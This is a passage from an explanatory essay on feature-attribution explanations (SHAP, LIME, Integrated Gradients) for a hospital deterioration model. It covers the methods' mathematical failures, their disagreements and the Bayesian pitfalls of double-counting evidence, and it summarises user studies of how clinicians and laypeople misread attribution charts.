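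One of their examples amounts to an alarm with three yes-or-no inputs that sounds if input 1 is present together with input 2 or input 3. If a patient has only input 3, the alarm is silent. The absence of input 1 is enough to guarantee silence, and no other minimal set of input values is, so inputs 2 and 3 are irrelevant. Counting an alarm as 1 and silence as 0, and treating all combinations as equally likely, the Shapley scores for inputs 1, 2 and 3 are −0.417, −0.042 and +0.083. Input 1's score is by far the largest in magnitude, but the irrelevant inputs also get nonzero scores.

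*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a more troubling case with two inputs, A and B. The outputs are rescaled here to risk points.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A = 0** | 0 | 80 |
| **A = 1** | 60 | 60 |

The patient has A = 1 and B = 1, so his prediction is 60. As long as A stays at 1, B makes no difference, so only A is relevant. If all four combinations are equally common, the average prediction is 50. Revealing A first moves the expected prediction from 50 to 60, and B then changes nothing. Revealing B first moves it from 50 to 70, and A then brings it back to 60. A's score is the average of +10 and −10, which is 0, and B's is the average of 0 and +20, which is 10. The display would show a bar only for B, even though changing B alone cannot change this patient's prediction.

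Huang and Marques-Silva prove that yes-or-no functions with such problems exist for any number of inputs above two or three, though the proof does not show how common they are. In a later paper, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024), the same group acknowledges two possible criticisms of its earlier examples: they might come from a small set of unusual cases, and they treat the classes a model predicts as if they were numbers.

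A more basic reply is that relevance and Shapley scores measure different things, so a mismatch between them is not an error in either. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this reply and rejects it, arguing that it is hard to see how a score of zero for an all-important input could mean anything that would not mislead decision-makers.

But in the two-input example, A's score of zero simply means that its effects on the expected prediction, +10 in one order and −10 in the other, average to zero. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, recommend treating explanations this way, as summary statistics whose connection to people's questions someone has to explain.

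The reply justifies the mathematics, but Huang and Marques-Silva are right that the display can mislead. A doctor who sees no bar for A will probably conclude that A doesn't matter, especially if the chart has a title such as "most important factors".

Relevance also has weaknesses as a guide. In the lactate and age model from the previous section, both inputs are relevant for the elderly man because changing either one changes his score, but the doctor can't tell from this which matters more. The guarantee must also hold for every combination of the other inputs, including ones that no real patient has.

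Létoffé and colleagues propose a correction that keeps Shapley's rule but changes the quantity it divides. They replace the expected prediction with a value that is 1 if holding a set of inputs fixed guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example, A alone is worth 1, B alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 1, so Shapley's rule gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. With this definition, an input scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

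However, the corrected scores are never negative, so they can't distinguish inputs that raised the risk from inputs that lowered it. They are also harder to compute. For some families of models that have fast exact algorithms for ordinary SHAP scores, computing the corrected scores is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) concludes that related scores, which count minimal explanations of each size, require counting that is intractable for almost any interesting class of models.

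A version that needs less computation runs the ordinary SHAP software on whether the model still gives the same prediction, instead of on the model's numerical output. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees from their earlier work, with 112 possible cases. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant input above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the modified version did so in none. But they had designed these trees to expose the problem, and the modified version comes with no general guarantee. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) still presents SHAP as a prime example of a method that provably lacks rigour.

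### When methods disagree about one prediction

Proofs cannot show how much the choice of method matters on ordinary data. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described a refused loan where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

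The researchers then applied six methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, to models for criminal risk, credit, news articles and photographs. They compared the inputs each method ranked highest, their order, and the signs of their scores.

- For a neural network that predicted criminal risk from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants.
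- For news articles, they compared the top 11 words. Most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of these words in the same position.
- For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked patches of the image almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. But when Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked individual pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model multiplies lactate by 2 and age by 1, with both on the same scale, and a patient has average lactate but is much older than average. A gradient ranks lactate first because the prediction is more sensitive to it. SHAP ranks age first because lactate contributes nothing to the gap between this patient's prediction and the average prediction. In the tests on tabular data, simple gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed closely with a method that multiplies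 each gradient by the input's value, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Much of the disagreement therefore probably arises because some methods measure sensitivity and others measure contribution.

Disagreement between methods would be harmless if users knew what each method measured. Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the criminal-risk model and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. When explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP about two-thirds of the time it was offered. These participants work with such tools and could compare methods, whereas a doctor on a ward sees only the method that the vendor picked.

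Later work shows why agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree about them more often, and lets the developer adjust how much they disagree. If a vendor did this, any agreement a hospital found between two methods would partly reflect how the vendor had trained the model.

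### When one method disagrees with itself

LIME can give different answers for the same patient because it makes its altered copies at random. For example, in the lactate and age model, there are four possible copies of the elderly man, and any three are enough to fit a weighted sum exactly. Suppose three runs each draw a different set of three.

| Copies drawn | Lactate's weight | Age's weight |
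|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, normal lactate, younger | 40 | 30 |
| Unaltered, normal lactate, both changed | 40 | 10 |
| Unaltered, younger, both changed | 20 | 30 |

In the third run, age ranks above lactate even though the model and the patient are the same. A real run draws many more copies, and with only two inputs the differences between runs would soon disappear. But 20 yes-or-no inputs allow more than a million different copies, and a run usually includes only a small fraction of them. KernelSHAP also samples and has a similar weakness, but TreeSHAP does not because it calculates its scores exactly.

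Using more copies makes the answer steadier but takes more computing time. It doesn't make different methods agree. Krishna and colleagues either increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing or used far more than the usual number, and they still found the disagreements described above.

### Tests with a known answer

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, checked explanations against known answers by writing the rules behind three artificial tasks. Each task had 20 inputs, but only five or six affected the outcome. The outcome depended on weighted sums of the inputs in one task, mostly on curved functions of a few inputs in another, and mainly on interactions in the third. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and repeated everything four times with new data.

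The table gives two results for each method. "Found" is the share of the truly most important inputs that the method ranked at the top, and "noise" is the share of its total attribution that went to inputs with no effect on the outcome. The last row shows the results of ranking the inputs at random and giving them all equal scores.

| Method | Weighted sums | Curved functions | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
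| SHAP | found 80%, noise 16% | found 52%, noise 41% | found 48%, noise 50% |
| LIME | found 92%, noise 17% | found 42%, noise 62% | found 37%, noise 63% |
| Integrated Gradients | found 69%, noise 25% | found 44%, noise 45% | found 46%, noise 53% |
| AGOP-IxG | found 90%, noise 7% | found 51%, noise 24% | found 52%, noise 40% |
| No information | found 25%, noise 75% | found 25%, noise 75% | found 30%, noise 70% |

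LIME was best at finding the important inputs when the outcome depended on weighted sums, but only slightly better than chance when the outcome depended on interactions. AGOP-IxG, which filters out gradient patterns that are rare in the training data, scored best on most measures, but it still gave 40% of its attribution to noise in the interaction task.

AGOP-IxG is Katakam's own method, and parts of the design favour it. For the two harder tasks, the answer key multiplies each input by a gradient, which is also how AGOP-IxG calculates its scores. A more general problem is that the key comes from the rule that generated the data, not from the trained network. The network fitted its training data perfectly, including random errors in the labels, so it may have learned to use some of the noise inputs. If it did, a method that gave those inputs nonzero scores would be marked down for describing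 the network accurately.

The correct scores were unknown for two real datasets, about income and credit card default. Katakam instead averaged each method's scores into an overall ranking, replaced the top-ranked inputs with their average values, retrained the network and measured how far its accuracy fell. The five methods performed almost equally. Integrated Gradients narrowly came first on the income data and LIME on the credit data, while AGOP-IxG came last on income. This test provides little evidence about the doctor's bars, because methods can rank inputs similarly across thousands of people and still give different scores for one patient.

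### Equally accurate models, different explanations

Another result on the income data matters more for a ward. For four of the five methods, removing the top-ranked 5% to 10% of inputs and retraining raised the network's accuracy slightly, from 81.5% to about 82%. Katakam suggests that the retrained network switched to other inputs that carried the same information. The removed inputs no longer varied, so an explanation of the new network could not give them any importance. Two networks of practically equal accuracy can therefore need quite different explanations. On the credit data, however, accuracy stayed below its original level whatever was removed.

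The three formulas in the previous section are the extreme case, since they give identical predictions for every real patient but different bars. If a vendor retrained the ward's model and moved from one formula to another, the longest bar could switch from lactate to age while every patient's score stayed the same. Both explanations would be faithful. The doctor would be wrong to infer that age had become more important to her patients' health, or that the old bars had been a mistake.

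### What a hospital could check

The doctor can't run most of these tests at the bedside, but her hospital can run them before it buys the software, or require the vendor to. Someone independent should review the results, because earlier research that Krishna and colleagues cite shows that a model's owner can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

Repeating the explanation is the easiest check. If the top two inputs change places across ten runs on the same patient, the display should not rank one above the other. An exact method gives the same scores every time, so the check is useful mainly for LIME and sampled versions of SHAP.

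It makes sense to compare two methods only when they measure contribution from the same reference group, and to compare the signs and the top few inputs rather than the lengths of the bars. If the methods then conflict, that is a reason to withhold the explanation until someone has found the cause. Agreement is weaker evidence because every complete method gives +10 for both P and Q, so adding more such methods would not reveal the difference between the two models.

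One check on heatmaps, which Katakam credits to Adebayo and colleagues (2018), is to randomise the model or its training data and draw the heatmap again. If the ward's software read chest X-rays and the heatmap looked much the same after random numbers had replaced everything the network had learned, the heatmap could not be showing what the network had learned. It might only be tracing the outlines of the ribs. A heatmap that does change passes this minimum test but may still misrepresent the model in other ways.

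After each retraining, the hospital could run the old and new versions on the same past patients and count how often the longest bar moves to a different input. Staff would then know in advance that the bars will change even if the scores do not.

The most direct check is to change an input and run the model again, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend over reading the answer off attribution scores. One extra run is enough to tell P from Q. In the example with the missing bar, setting A to 0 moves the prediction from 60 to 80, and setting B to 0 leaves it at 60, which the display did not show. Changing one input at a time can still miss something. If either of two abnormal results is enough to trigger an alarm and the patient has both, correcting one changes nothing, so the model appears not to use either one. The hospital would have to change them together, and the number of combinations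 grows quickly with the number of inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it could take about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting that a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an image, even if the model's output never changes abruptly.

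## The logic of combining an explained prediction with other evidence

Suppose the hospital has made these checks and found that the bars describe the model well. The doctor still has to combine the risk score with what the family told her. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, and working through it shows which parts of the display she needs.

### Counting the lactate twice

A simpler model uses only lactate to estimate the probability of deterioration. Of 1,000 past patients on the ward, 100 deteriorated and 900 did not, so the odds of deterioration before any test are 1 to 9. Lactate was raised in 60 of the 100 who deteriorated (60%) and 90 of the 900 who did not (10%), so a raised result is six times as common among patients who deteriorate. This figure is the likelihood ratio of a raised result. Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio, so the elderly man's odds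 become 6 to 9, and the model reports a probability of 40%.

Families remarked that the patient was not himself in 60% of the cases that ended in deterioration and in 20% of the others, so the remark has a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds of 6 to 9 by 3 gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, so the doctor should now put the man's risk at 67%.

But the display also shows a long lactate bar next to the 40%. If she thinks "the score is 40%, his lactate is high and his family is worried", she may multiply the odds by 6 again for the lactate. That gives 108 to 9, or 12 to 1, which is 92%. All three facts are true, but the 40% already includes the lactate. Her figure implies that one in thirteen patients like this man stays stable, when one in three does.

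Double counting also exaggerates reassuring evidence. For a patient with normal lactate, the model's prediction is 5%, and the family's remark should raise that to 13%. A doctor who counts the normal lactate again ends up at 6%.

The table gives the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome across all 1,000 patients. Deterioration counts as 1 and stability as 0, so lower values are better.

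| What the doctor goes by | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 10% for every patient | 0.090 |
| The family's report alone | 0.083 |
| The model's score alone | 0.074 |
| Both, each counted once | 0.067 |
| Both, with lactate counted twice | 0.088 |

A decision-maker who counts each piece of evidence once predicts better than either source alone, which is called complementarity. Counting the lactate twice gives worse predictions than copying the model's score, and hardly better ones than predicting 10% for every patient.

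Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, assume that when a person and an algorithm work together, their combined error in each type of case lies between their separate errors. Together they can then beat both the person and the algorithm overall only by relying more on whichever is more accurate in each type of case. A doctor who multiplies odds correctly can do better than this assumption allows, because she uses both pieces of evidence on the same patient.

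### Why the input list is enough

A line on the screen saying "this score uses lactate" would prevent the error. The length of the lactate bar would add almost nothing, as the general rule shows. Write $D$ for deterioration, $\bar{D}$ for no deterioration, $x$ for the model's inputs and $r$ for the family's report. Then

$$\frac{P(D \mid x, r)}{P(\bar{D} \mid x, r)} = \frac{P(D \mid x)}{P(\bar{D} \mid x)} \times \frac{P(r \mid D, x)}{P(r \mid \bar{D}, x)}.$$

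The first factor on the right is the model's score, expressed as odds. The second is the likelihood ratio of the report among patients with the same inputs. No term depends on how much of the score came from lactate.

On another ward, one patient in four might deteriorate, so the odds start at 1 to 3, and raised lactate might only double them. The score is again 40%, and the family's report again raises it to 67%. The lactate bar would be much shorter than on the first ward, but the doctor's final estimate is the same.

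The rule requires the score to be a real probability. The Deterioration Index is not one, since only about one in five patients at Stanford's alert threshold of 65 went on to need emergency help. A doctor who read 65 as 65% would start from odds of almost 2 to 1 instead of about 1 to 4, and she could not discover the mistake from the bars or an input list.

### When the report overlaps with the score

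The answer of 67% assumes that the report is independent of lactate given the outcome. In other words, among patients who will deteriorate, families are equally likely to speak up whether lactate is raised or normal, and the same holds among patients who will stay stable. Without this assumption, the doctor needs the likelihood ratio of the report among patients with raised lactate, which may not be 3.

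The table gives three possibilities for the 150 patients with raised lactate. In all three, across the whole ward, the families of 60% of deteriorating patients and 20% of stable patients speak up.

| Relation between lactate and the report | Families who speak up: 60 who deteriorate | Families who speak up: 90 who stay stable | Likelihood ratio | Risk after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the outcome | 36 | 18 | 3 | 67% |
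| A shared cause | 48 | 36 | 2 | 57% |
| Report picks out harmless cases | 48 | 12 | 6 | 80% |

The second row could arise if poor circulation both raises lactate and makes patients drowsy, whatever happens to them later. The report would then partly repeat the information from the blood test. The third row could arise if many stable patients have raised lactate for a harmless reason and seem well to their families. The report would then be more informative than usual, because it distinguishes dangerous cases from harmless ones.

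The lactate bar is the same length in all three rows, so the doctor can't use it to tell them apart. The input list at least helps her see that she should ask how often she would hear this remark about a stable patient with raised lactate. If the list also includes the coma scale, she should expect the remark to overlap more with the model's inputs, and adjust the prediction less.

### What a missing bar can mean

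Now suppose the model has many inputs, and the doctor has noticed that the man is confused, but the display has no bar for confusion. Suppose also that confusion would triple the odds if the score did not already reflect it.

If the model's inputs included no measure of confusion, the doctor should multiply the odds by 3, which raises the probability from 40% to 67%.

Alternatively, the model may have included the coma scale but given it little weight, because it barely improved predictions for past patients with similar results. In that case, 40% is still the best estimate.

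Or the model may have received the coma scale but relied on a correlated input instead, like the earlier model that used lactate and ignored age. In that case, the score already reflects most of the information in the confusion, so she should again stay near 40%.

The bar for the coma scale is missing in all three cases, but the right answer is 67% in one and about 40% in the other two. A list of the model's inputs distinguishes the first case from the others because it shows whether the model received the coma scale. The list also works when the bar is missing for other reasons, such as effects that cancel out or a reference group made up entirely of confused patients, since the model did receive the input in those cases.

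One limit of a list is that a model may receive an input but use it badly, leaving some of its information for the doctor to use. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in a model that judged whether videos were deepfakes (fakes made by neural networks). The model had the whole video but made little use of some visible features that could have improved its predictions.

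A list without the patient's values can also leave out information the doctor needs. The same paper describes two signals that predict nothing individually but determine the outcome together. Suppose a patient deteriorates if exactly one of two tests is positive, each test is positive half the time, and the two are independent. A model that uses only the first test must predict 50% for everyone, so the test's SHAP bar is always zero. But a doctor who privately knows the second result needs the first more than anything else on the screen. She would have to see the result itself, because the bar is zero whether the test is positive or negative.

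### Weight of evidence

Statisticians call the logarithm of a likelihood ratio the *weight of evidence*. For a piece of evidence $e$,

$$w(e) = \ln \frac{P(e \mid D)}{P(e \mid \bar{D})}.$$

Raised lactate has a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, and the family's report has a weight of ln 3, or 1.10. The starting odds of 1 to 9 are −2.20 on the same scale. The three numbers add to 0.69, which is ln 2, so the odds are 2 to 1 as before. Weights of independent evidence can be added because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If the doctor starts from the model's 40%, which is −0.41, and adds 1.10 for the family's report, she gets the same 0.69.

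Attribution scores in general can't be added to other evidence in this way. The man's lactate bar is 30 percentage points long, from the average prediction of 10% to his 40%. The family's report alone would raise 10% to 25%, a gain of 15 points. Adding both gains to 10% gives 55%, which is too low, because the same report raises the prediction for a patient already at 40% by 27 points, to 67%.

SHAP bars in log-odds are closer to weights of evidence, but they have a different baseline. SHAP measures them from the average log-odds of the reference patients, here −2.62, whereas the weight of evidence is measured from the log-odds of the average risk, −2.20. The SHAP baseline is lower because most patients have normal lactate and very low predicted odds. The lactate bar is therefore 2.21 long, although the weight of evidence is 1.79. A doctor who read the bar as a weight would think that raised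 lactate multiplies the odds by 9 instead of 6.

When pieces of evidence overlap, even their true weights can be divided in more than one way. In the "shared cause" row of the table above, lactate and the report together have a weight of 2.48. If lactate comes first, it accounts for 1.79 and the report adds 0.69. If the report comes first, it accounts for 1.10 and lactate adds 1.39. Shapley's rule would average the two orders, but the doctor needs only the total, which is the score itself, and the weight of whatever else she knows. Researchers have tried showing decision-makers true weights of evidence instead of SHAP scores, but she would still have to leave those weights out of her own sum because the score already includes them.

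### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from the bars

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a more general result. They imagine someone who knows how often every combination of inputs, predictions, explanations and outcomes occurs. For each patient this ideal reasoner works out the probabilities by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. Write $R_V$ for her average payoff when she has the information $V$. If $X$ is everything she knows about the patient, including the model's inputs, $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction and $Z$ is the explanation, their Proposition 1 states that

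$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

The explanation adds no information to the inputs and the prediction because the software computes it from them. Two patients with the same inputs and the same prediction get the same explanation, so it cannot help show which of them will deteriorate. The proof relies on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that nobody can raise the best attainable payoff by reprocessing information they already have.

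Private evidence does not change this result. The family's remark is part of $X$, and the ideal reasoner combines it with the lactate result directly.

The same argument applies to the prediction. Someone who has all the inputs and reasons perfectly doesn't need the model either, so $R_{X \cup \hat{Y}} = R_X$. Yet a hospital has good reason to show doctors a prediction, since nobody can combine 31 measurements in her head every 15 minutes. Explanations could also help despite the proposition, but only if real doctors fall short of the ideal in some way.

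### Where real doctors differ

**The doctor may not be able to see the inputs.** Suppose the model reads lactate and the coma scale, and two patients both have a score of 40%. One has raised lactate and a normal coma scale. The other has normal lactate, but a nurse has recorded confusion. Both families say that the patient is not himself. For the first patient this is new information, and the risk rises to 67%. For the second it may only repeat what the nurse recorded, so the risk stays near 40%. A list of the model's inputs is identical for both patients, but the bars show which result drove each score. This is the strongest argument for bars over a bare list. However, a list that included each patient's results would work as well, because the doctor needs to know only which result is abnormal, not how many points it contributed.

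The proposition also assumes that the explanation contains only what the software can compute from the inputs and the prediction. This holds for ordinary feature-importance displays. SHAP uses a group of reference patients, but the group is the same for everyone. LIME makes randomly altered copies of the patient's data, but the random changes are unrelated to the patient's outcome.

Extra information can't make an ideal reasoner less accurate on average, because an ideal reasoner knows how each input bears on the outcome. Doctors often don't, so extra information can make their estimates worse. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who estimates an outcome from up to three independent tests. The tests' true weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. She knows the second weight but believes the first is 0.8 and the third is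 0.15. Her average squared error is 0.14 if she sees no results and 0.0925 if she sees the second and third. With all three it rises to 0.2525, because she badly overrates the first test, which is the most informative.

If the first test is withheld, however, she never learns how much weight it deserves. Suppose she learns a test's true weight after using it once. By the third patient, her total error is then lower if she has seen all three tests from the start. The example is about which results to show, but it also applies to the bars used to explain a prediction. A long lactate bar could help a doctor who gives lactate too little weight but harm one who already gives it too much.

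A doctor who relies on the model also needs to know how it behaves. The ideal reasoner knows how often a score of 40% is right for each kind of patient. If the ward's doctor is unsure whether the current version uses the coma scale, a bar for it would show that it does and change her answer from 67% to 40%. Bars can also expose a bad model, as when LIME showed that a text classifier was relying on message headers. This information is about the model rather than this patient, so she would need to learn it only once, and the hospital could put it in a manual.

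Real people also miscalculate and overlook information they can see. In the deepfake data, which came from an earlier experiment, participants watched each video, gave a probability that it was fake, and could revise it after seeing the model's prediction. Of seven visible features, a flickering face was the one people had neglected most and the model had used best. Seeing the prediction reduced the neglect, but much usable information remained unused. The paper suggests that an explanation might direct people's attention to such features, but the experiment did not test any explanations.

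In an appendix, Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how explanations might help three kinds of imperfect decision-maker. The first sees only a blurred version of the inputs, and may find it easier to learn how outcomes relate to the bars than to the raw measurements. The second judges the probabilities correctly but chooses erratically. She could compare the bars with her own understanding of the case, estimate how likely the prediction is to be right, and use that estimate to decide whether to follow it. This works only if sensible-looking bars tend to accompany correct predictions, and Fok and Weld's film review shows that they need not. The third knows nothing about how inputs or predictions relate to outcomes. Bars can't help her, because she has no basis for judging them. She would need to be told directly how likely the prediction is to be correct.

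### How much there is to gain

The same paper turns this reasoning into a way of checking whether an explanation has any chance of helping, using three quantities.

The *theoretic value of explanation* is $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the ideal reasoner's payoff when she knows all the inputs minus her payoff when she knows only the base rate. It depends on the decision and the data but not on the explanation method. If it is close to zero, no explanation of the model can make much difference.

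The *human-complementary value* is $R_X - R_{A^H}$, where $A^H$ stands for the decisions that people make without the explanation, which the ideal reasoner treats as evidence. The difference measures the information that people have not yet used. If people have private evidence, their decisions can contain information that the model's inputs lack, and the researcher then has to include both the decisions and the inputs in the upper limit.

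The *behavioural value* is the average change in people's payoff when they receive the explanation, which only an experiment can measure.

To illustrate the first two, the researchers used public datasets of hospital records and chest X-rays. A model predicted heart dysfunction from the X-ray, and the correct answer came from blood tests for two markers of it. The decision was whether to order an invasive biopsy. Ordering one earned 1 point if the patient had heart dysfunction and 0 if not, while not ordering one always earned 0.5.

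The theoretic value, the most that any decision-maker could gain from the inputs, was about 0.12 points per patient, or roughly 25% of what the ideal reasoner could earn from the base rate alone. On their own, LIME scores, SHAP scores and a display of the most similar past case were all worth far less than that, and the LIME and SHAP scores were worth less than the display. A doctor would therefore have to get most of the gain from the X-ray itself, perhaps by looking at it more carefully after seeing the explanation.

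The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the simulated human decisions must have contained almost no useful information beyond the base rate. The researchers produced these decisions by applying a rule to findings in the radiologists' written reports, and the rule may be at fault rather than the radiologists. They also chose the payoffs for demonstration, so the 0.12 shows how the method works and is not an estimate for real biopsies. The researchers have also applied the framework to two published experiments with people.

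They use it to dispute Fok and Weld's claim that explanations improve decisions only if they let a person check the answer. A statement that the model is unreliable is not evidence about whether this man will deteriorate, but it could lead the doctor to give more weight to his family. This is a fair objection to the claim as a general rule, but a weaker defence of feature-importance bars, which give no information about reliability.

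### When the display shows only some inputs

Most displays show only the top few bars, so the software has also chosen what the doctor sees. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse this choice for a display that reveals a few of a case's inputs and no prediction. They distinguish two readers. A *naive* reader learns from the values on the screen and ignores why the software picked them. A *sophisticated* reader knows the selection rule and learns from the choice as well. (This naivety differs from the naive advice weighting found in experiments, where people give a prediction the same weight whatever they know themselves.)

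Suppose there are two tests, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the software can show only one result. It shows the first test if the results agree and the second if they differ. A sophisticated reader who sees "test 1: positive" knows both are positive, while a naive reader still thinks the second test has a 50% chance of being positive.

A rule that suits one kind of reader can badly mislead or underserve the other. In one of the paper's examples, one input is 0 or 1 and the other is 0 or a large odd number, such as 9. The software can choose which input to show in a way that lets a sophisticated reader work out both. Under that rule, the naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always showed the input that can be 9. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is also NP-hard, even with yes-or-no inputs and room to show only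 one. For naive readers, the software can try every small set of inputs.

If the doctor knows that her display shows the two longest of 31 bars, she can infer that any missing bar is shorter than the second one she sees. This limits how much the patient's confusion could have contributed to the score, but it does not tell her whether the model received that information. The 29 hidden bars could also together outweigh the two visible ones.

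A naive reader's estimates are sometimes more accurate when she is shown less. Suppose a patient has problem A, problem B or neither, with equal probability. A reader who sees nothing gives each problem a chance of one in three. If the software correctly reports that A is absent, she raises her estimate for B to one in two. For a patient with neither problem, this increases her total squared error from 0.22 to 0.25. But the software can determine that the report would make her estimates worse only if it has already determined that B is absent too.

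This matters for the paper's most striking result, which comes from survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis, each with 43 features and a value reported by its owner. Guo and Spiess simulated a naive buyer who used the revealed features to estimate the value and fill in the remaining features. The loss in the table is 1 when the buyer sees nothing, and lower is better.

| What the simulated buyer sees | Loss |
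|---|---|
| The same ten features for every home | 0.385 |
| All 43 features | 0.236 |
| Ten features chosen for each home | 0.160 |
| Features chosen for each home until another would make the estimate worse | 0.132 |

Ten well-chosen features led to better estimates than all 43, and so did the last rule, which typically stopped at 25. Guo and Spiess explain that features of little importance can add noise to the buyer's estimate of the value. However, the rule chose each home's features by checking which ones brought the buyer's estimates closest to the truth, including the value the owner had reported. If a modest house had a high value, the rule could reveal its large bathroom and hide its small plot. The choice of features therefore gave the buyer some information about the value, even if she never thought about why she was seeing them.

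A hospital can't use this rule, because it would have to know whether the patient would deteriorate before choosing which inputs to show. It could choose inputs based on the model's prediction instead, but then the doctor would see the results that best supported the score, even when the score was wrong. Only one rule in the table needs no knowledge of the individual case. It shows the same ten features every time, and it did worse than showing all 43.

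Guo and Spiess prove that private evidence can never increase a sophisticated reader's average error, so a designer choosing an explanation without knowing what evidence she has can safely plan for a reader who has none. The proof does not extend to naive readers, such as a doctor who takes the displayed inputs at face value and then adds the family's remark.

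## Studies of how people read the scores

In the calculations so far, the doctor could combine her evidence badly, but we assumed she understood what each bar meant. Researchers have tested whether people do understand the bars by showing them explanations and asking what follows from each one. People are good at picking out the longest bar but much worse at recognising which questions they cannot answer from the bars.

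### Reading more than the chart shows

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people recruited online four kinds of explanation: a display of the model itself, a map of which input values lead to which prediction, a counterfactual, and feature importance. The models were a logistic regression and a decision tree, which are simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so participants' false beliefs could not be due to inaccurate explanations.

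Participants judged two statements about each explanation, one that restated something the explanation showed and one about something it left open. The study tested whether they noticed that the explanation didn't settle the second statement. For example, the doctor might read that the man's score would have stayed below the alert line if his lactate had been normal. She may conclude that lactate is the most important input, but a counterfactual contains no information about importance.

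For all four kinds of explanation, participants found it easier to recognise what the explanation showed than what it left open. They understood feature importance and the map more easily than the counterfactual and the model itself, but they also over-interpreted the first two more often.

People who correctly identified what an explanation showed were more confident than people who did not, but people who recognised an explanation's limits were less confident than those who missed them. A doctor who feels sure that she has understood her two bars may be right about which is longer but wrong about what she inferred from it.

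The ranking of the four explanations is less certain than the general pattern because there was only one statement of each kind per explanation. Each explanation's result therefore depends partly on how tempting that particular false inference was.

People also confuse explanations of one prediction with explanations of the whole model. Xuan and colleagues cite a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people who saw explanations of individual predictions drew conclusions about the model in general. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' own study made the opposite mistake and read facts about individual cases into general explanations. A doctor on a ward could easily make either mistake. After seeing long bars for lactate all week, she may conclude that the model relies mostly on lactate. If the manual ranks lactate first, she may assume that lactate drove a particular patient's score.

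### Which chart, and which readers

Some of these mistakes might come from poor chart design, which a vendor could fix. Collaris and colleagues compared the plain bar chart, the waterfall plot and the force plot in their house-price experiments. The first experiment had 267 participants and the second had 279, all online workers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw two of the three chart types, for two different houses, and answered nine questions about each.

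The table converts the statistical estimates from the first experiment into the chance that a typical participant answered a question correctly.

| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most? | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Does a feature raise or lower the price? | 44% | 47% | 44% |
| What do several features add up to? | 49% | 56% | 40% |

On the last question, people did slightly better with the waterfall plot, which is designed to show addition, than with the bar chart, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They did worse with the force plot, especially if they saw it first. Those who had already worked with another chart did nearly as well with it as with the other charts.

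In the second experiment, the researchers fixed two apparent design faults. They made the waterfall plot run from top to bottom and put positive contributions on the right of the force plot. Neither change clearly improved the answers. They tentatively recommend the plain bar chart because it is simpler than the waterfall plot and works as well.

Besides the general cause, a specific misreading lowered the scores in the second row. Two of the four questions about direction asked how the predicted price would change if a feature increased. A SHAP chart does not show this, as models P and Q illustrated, but 91% of participants answered that the price would rise or fall. This is the most precise estimate available of how common any one misreading is.

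Collaris and colleagues suspect that people answered from common sense, reasoning that more crime makes a neighbourhood less attractive, so a higher crime rate would lower the prediction. This confuses the housing market with the model, and the mistake is hard to unlearn because the answer will often be correct. A doctor who assumes that a lower lactate would lower the score will usually be right, but her answer comes from her knowledge of medicine, and the bar does not show her when the model behaves differently for a particular patient.

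Some of the errors came from the wording of the questions. One question asked for the *smallest* set of features that would lift the price above a given value, and 52% of participants would have been right if any set that did so had counted. Leaving out the two hardest questions did not change the comparison between charts.

Two studies give a hospital no reason to think that its data team will catch the misreadings its doctors make. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about explanation tools that included SHAP plots. Few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted them too much. Six years later, Collaris and colleagues pooled their two experiments and found that people who reported more knowledge of AI rated the charts as more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.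 The effect was small, and the participants were online workers describing their own knowledge, so it does not mean that real experts read charts worse than beginners.

### Adding up the bars

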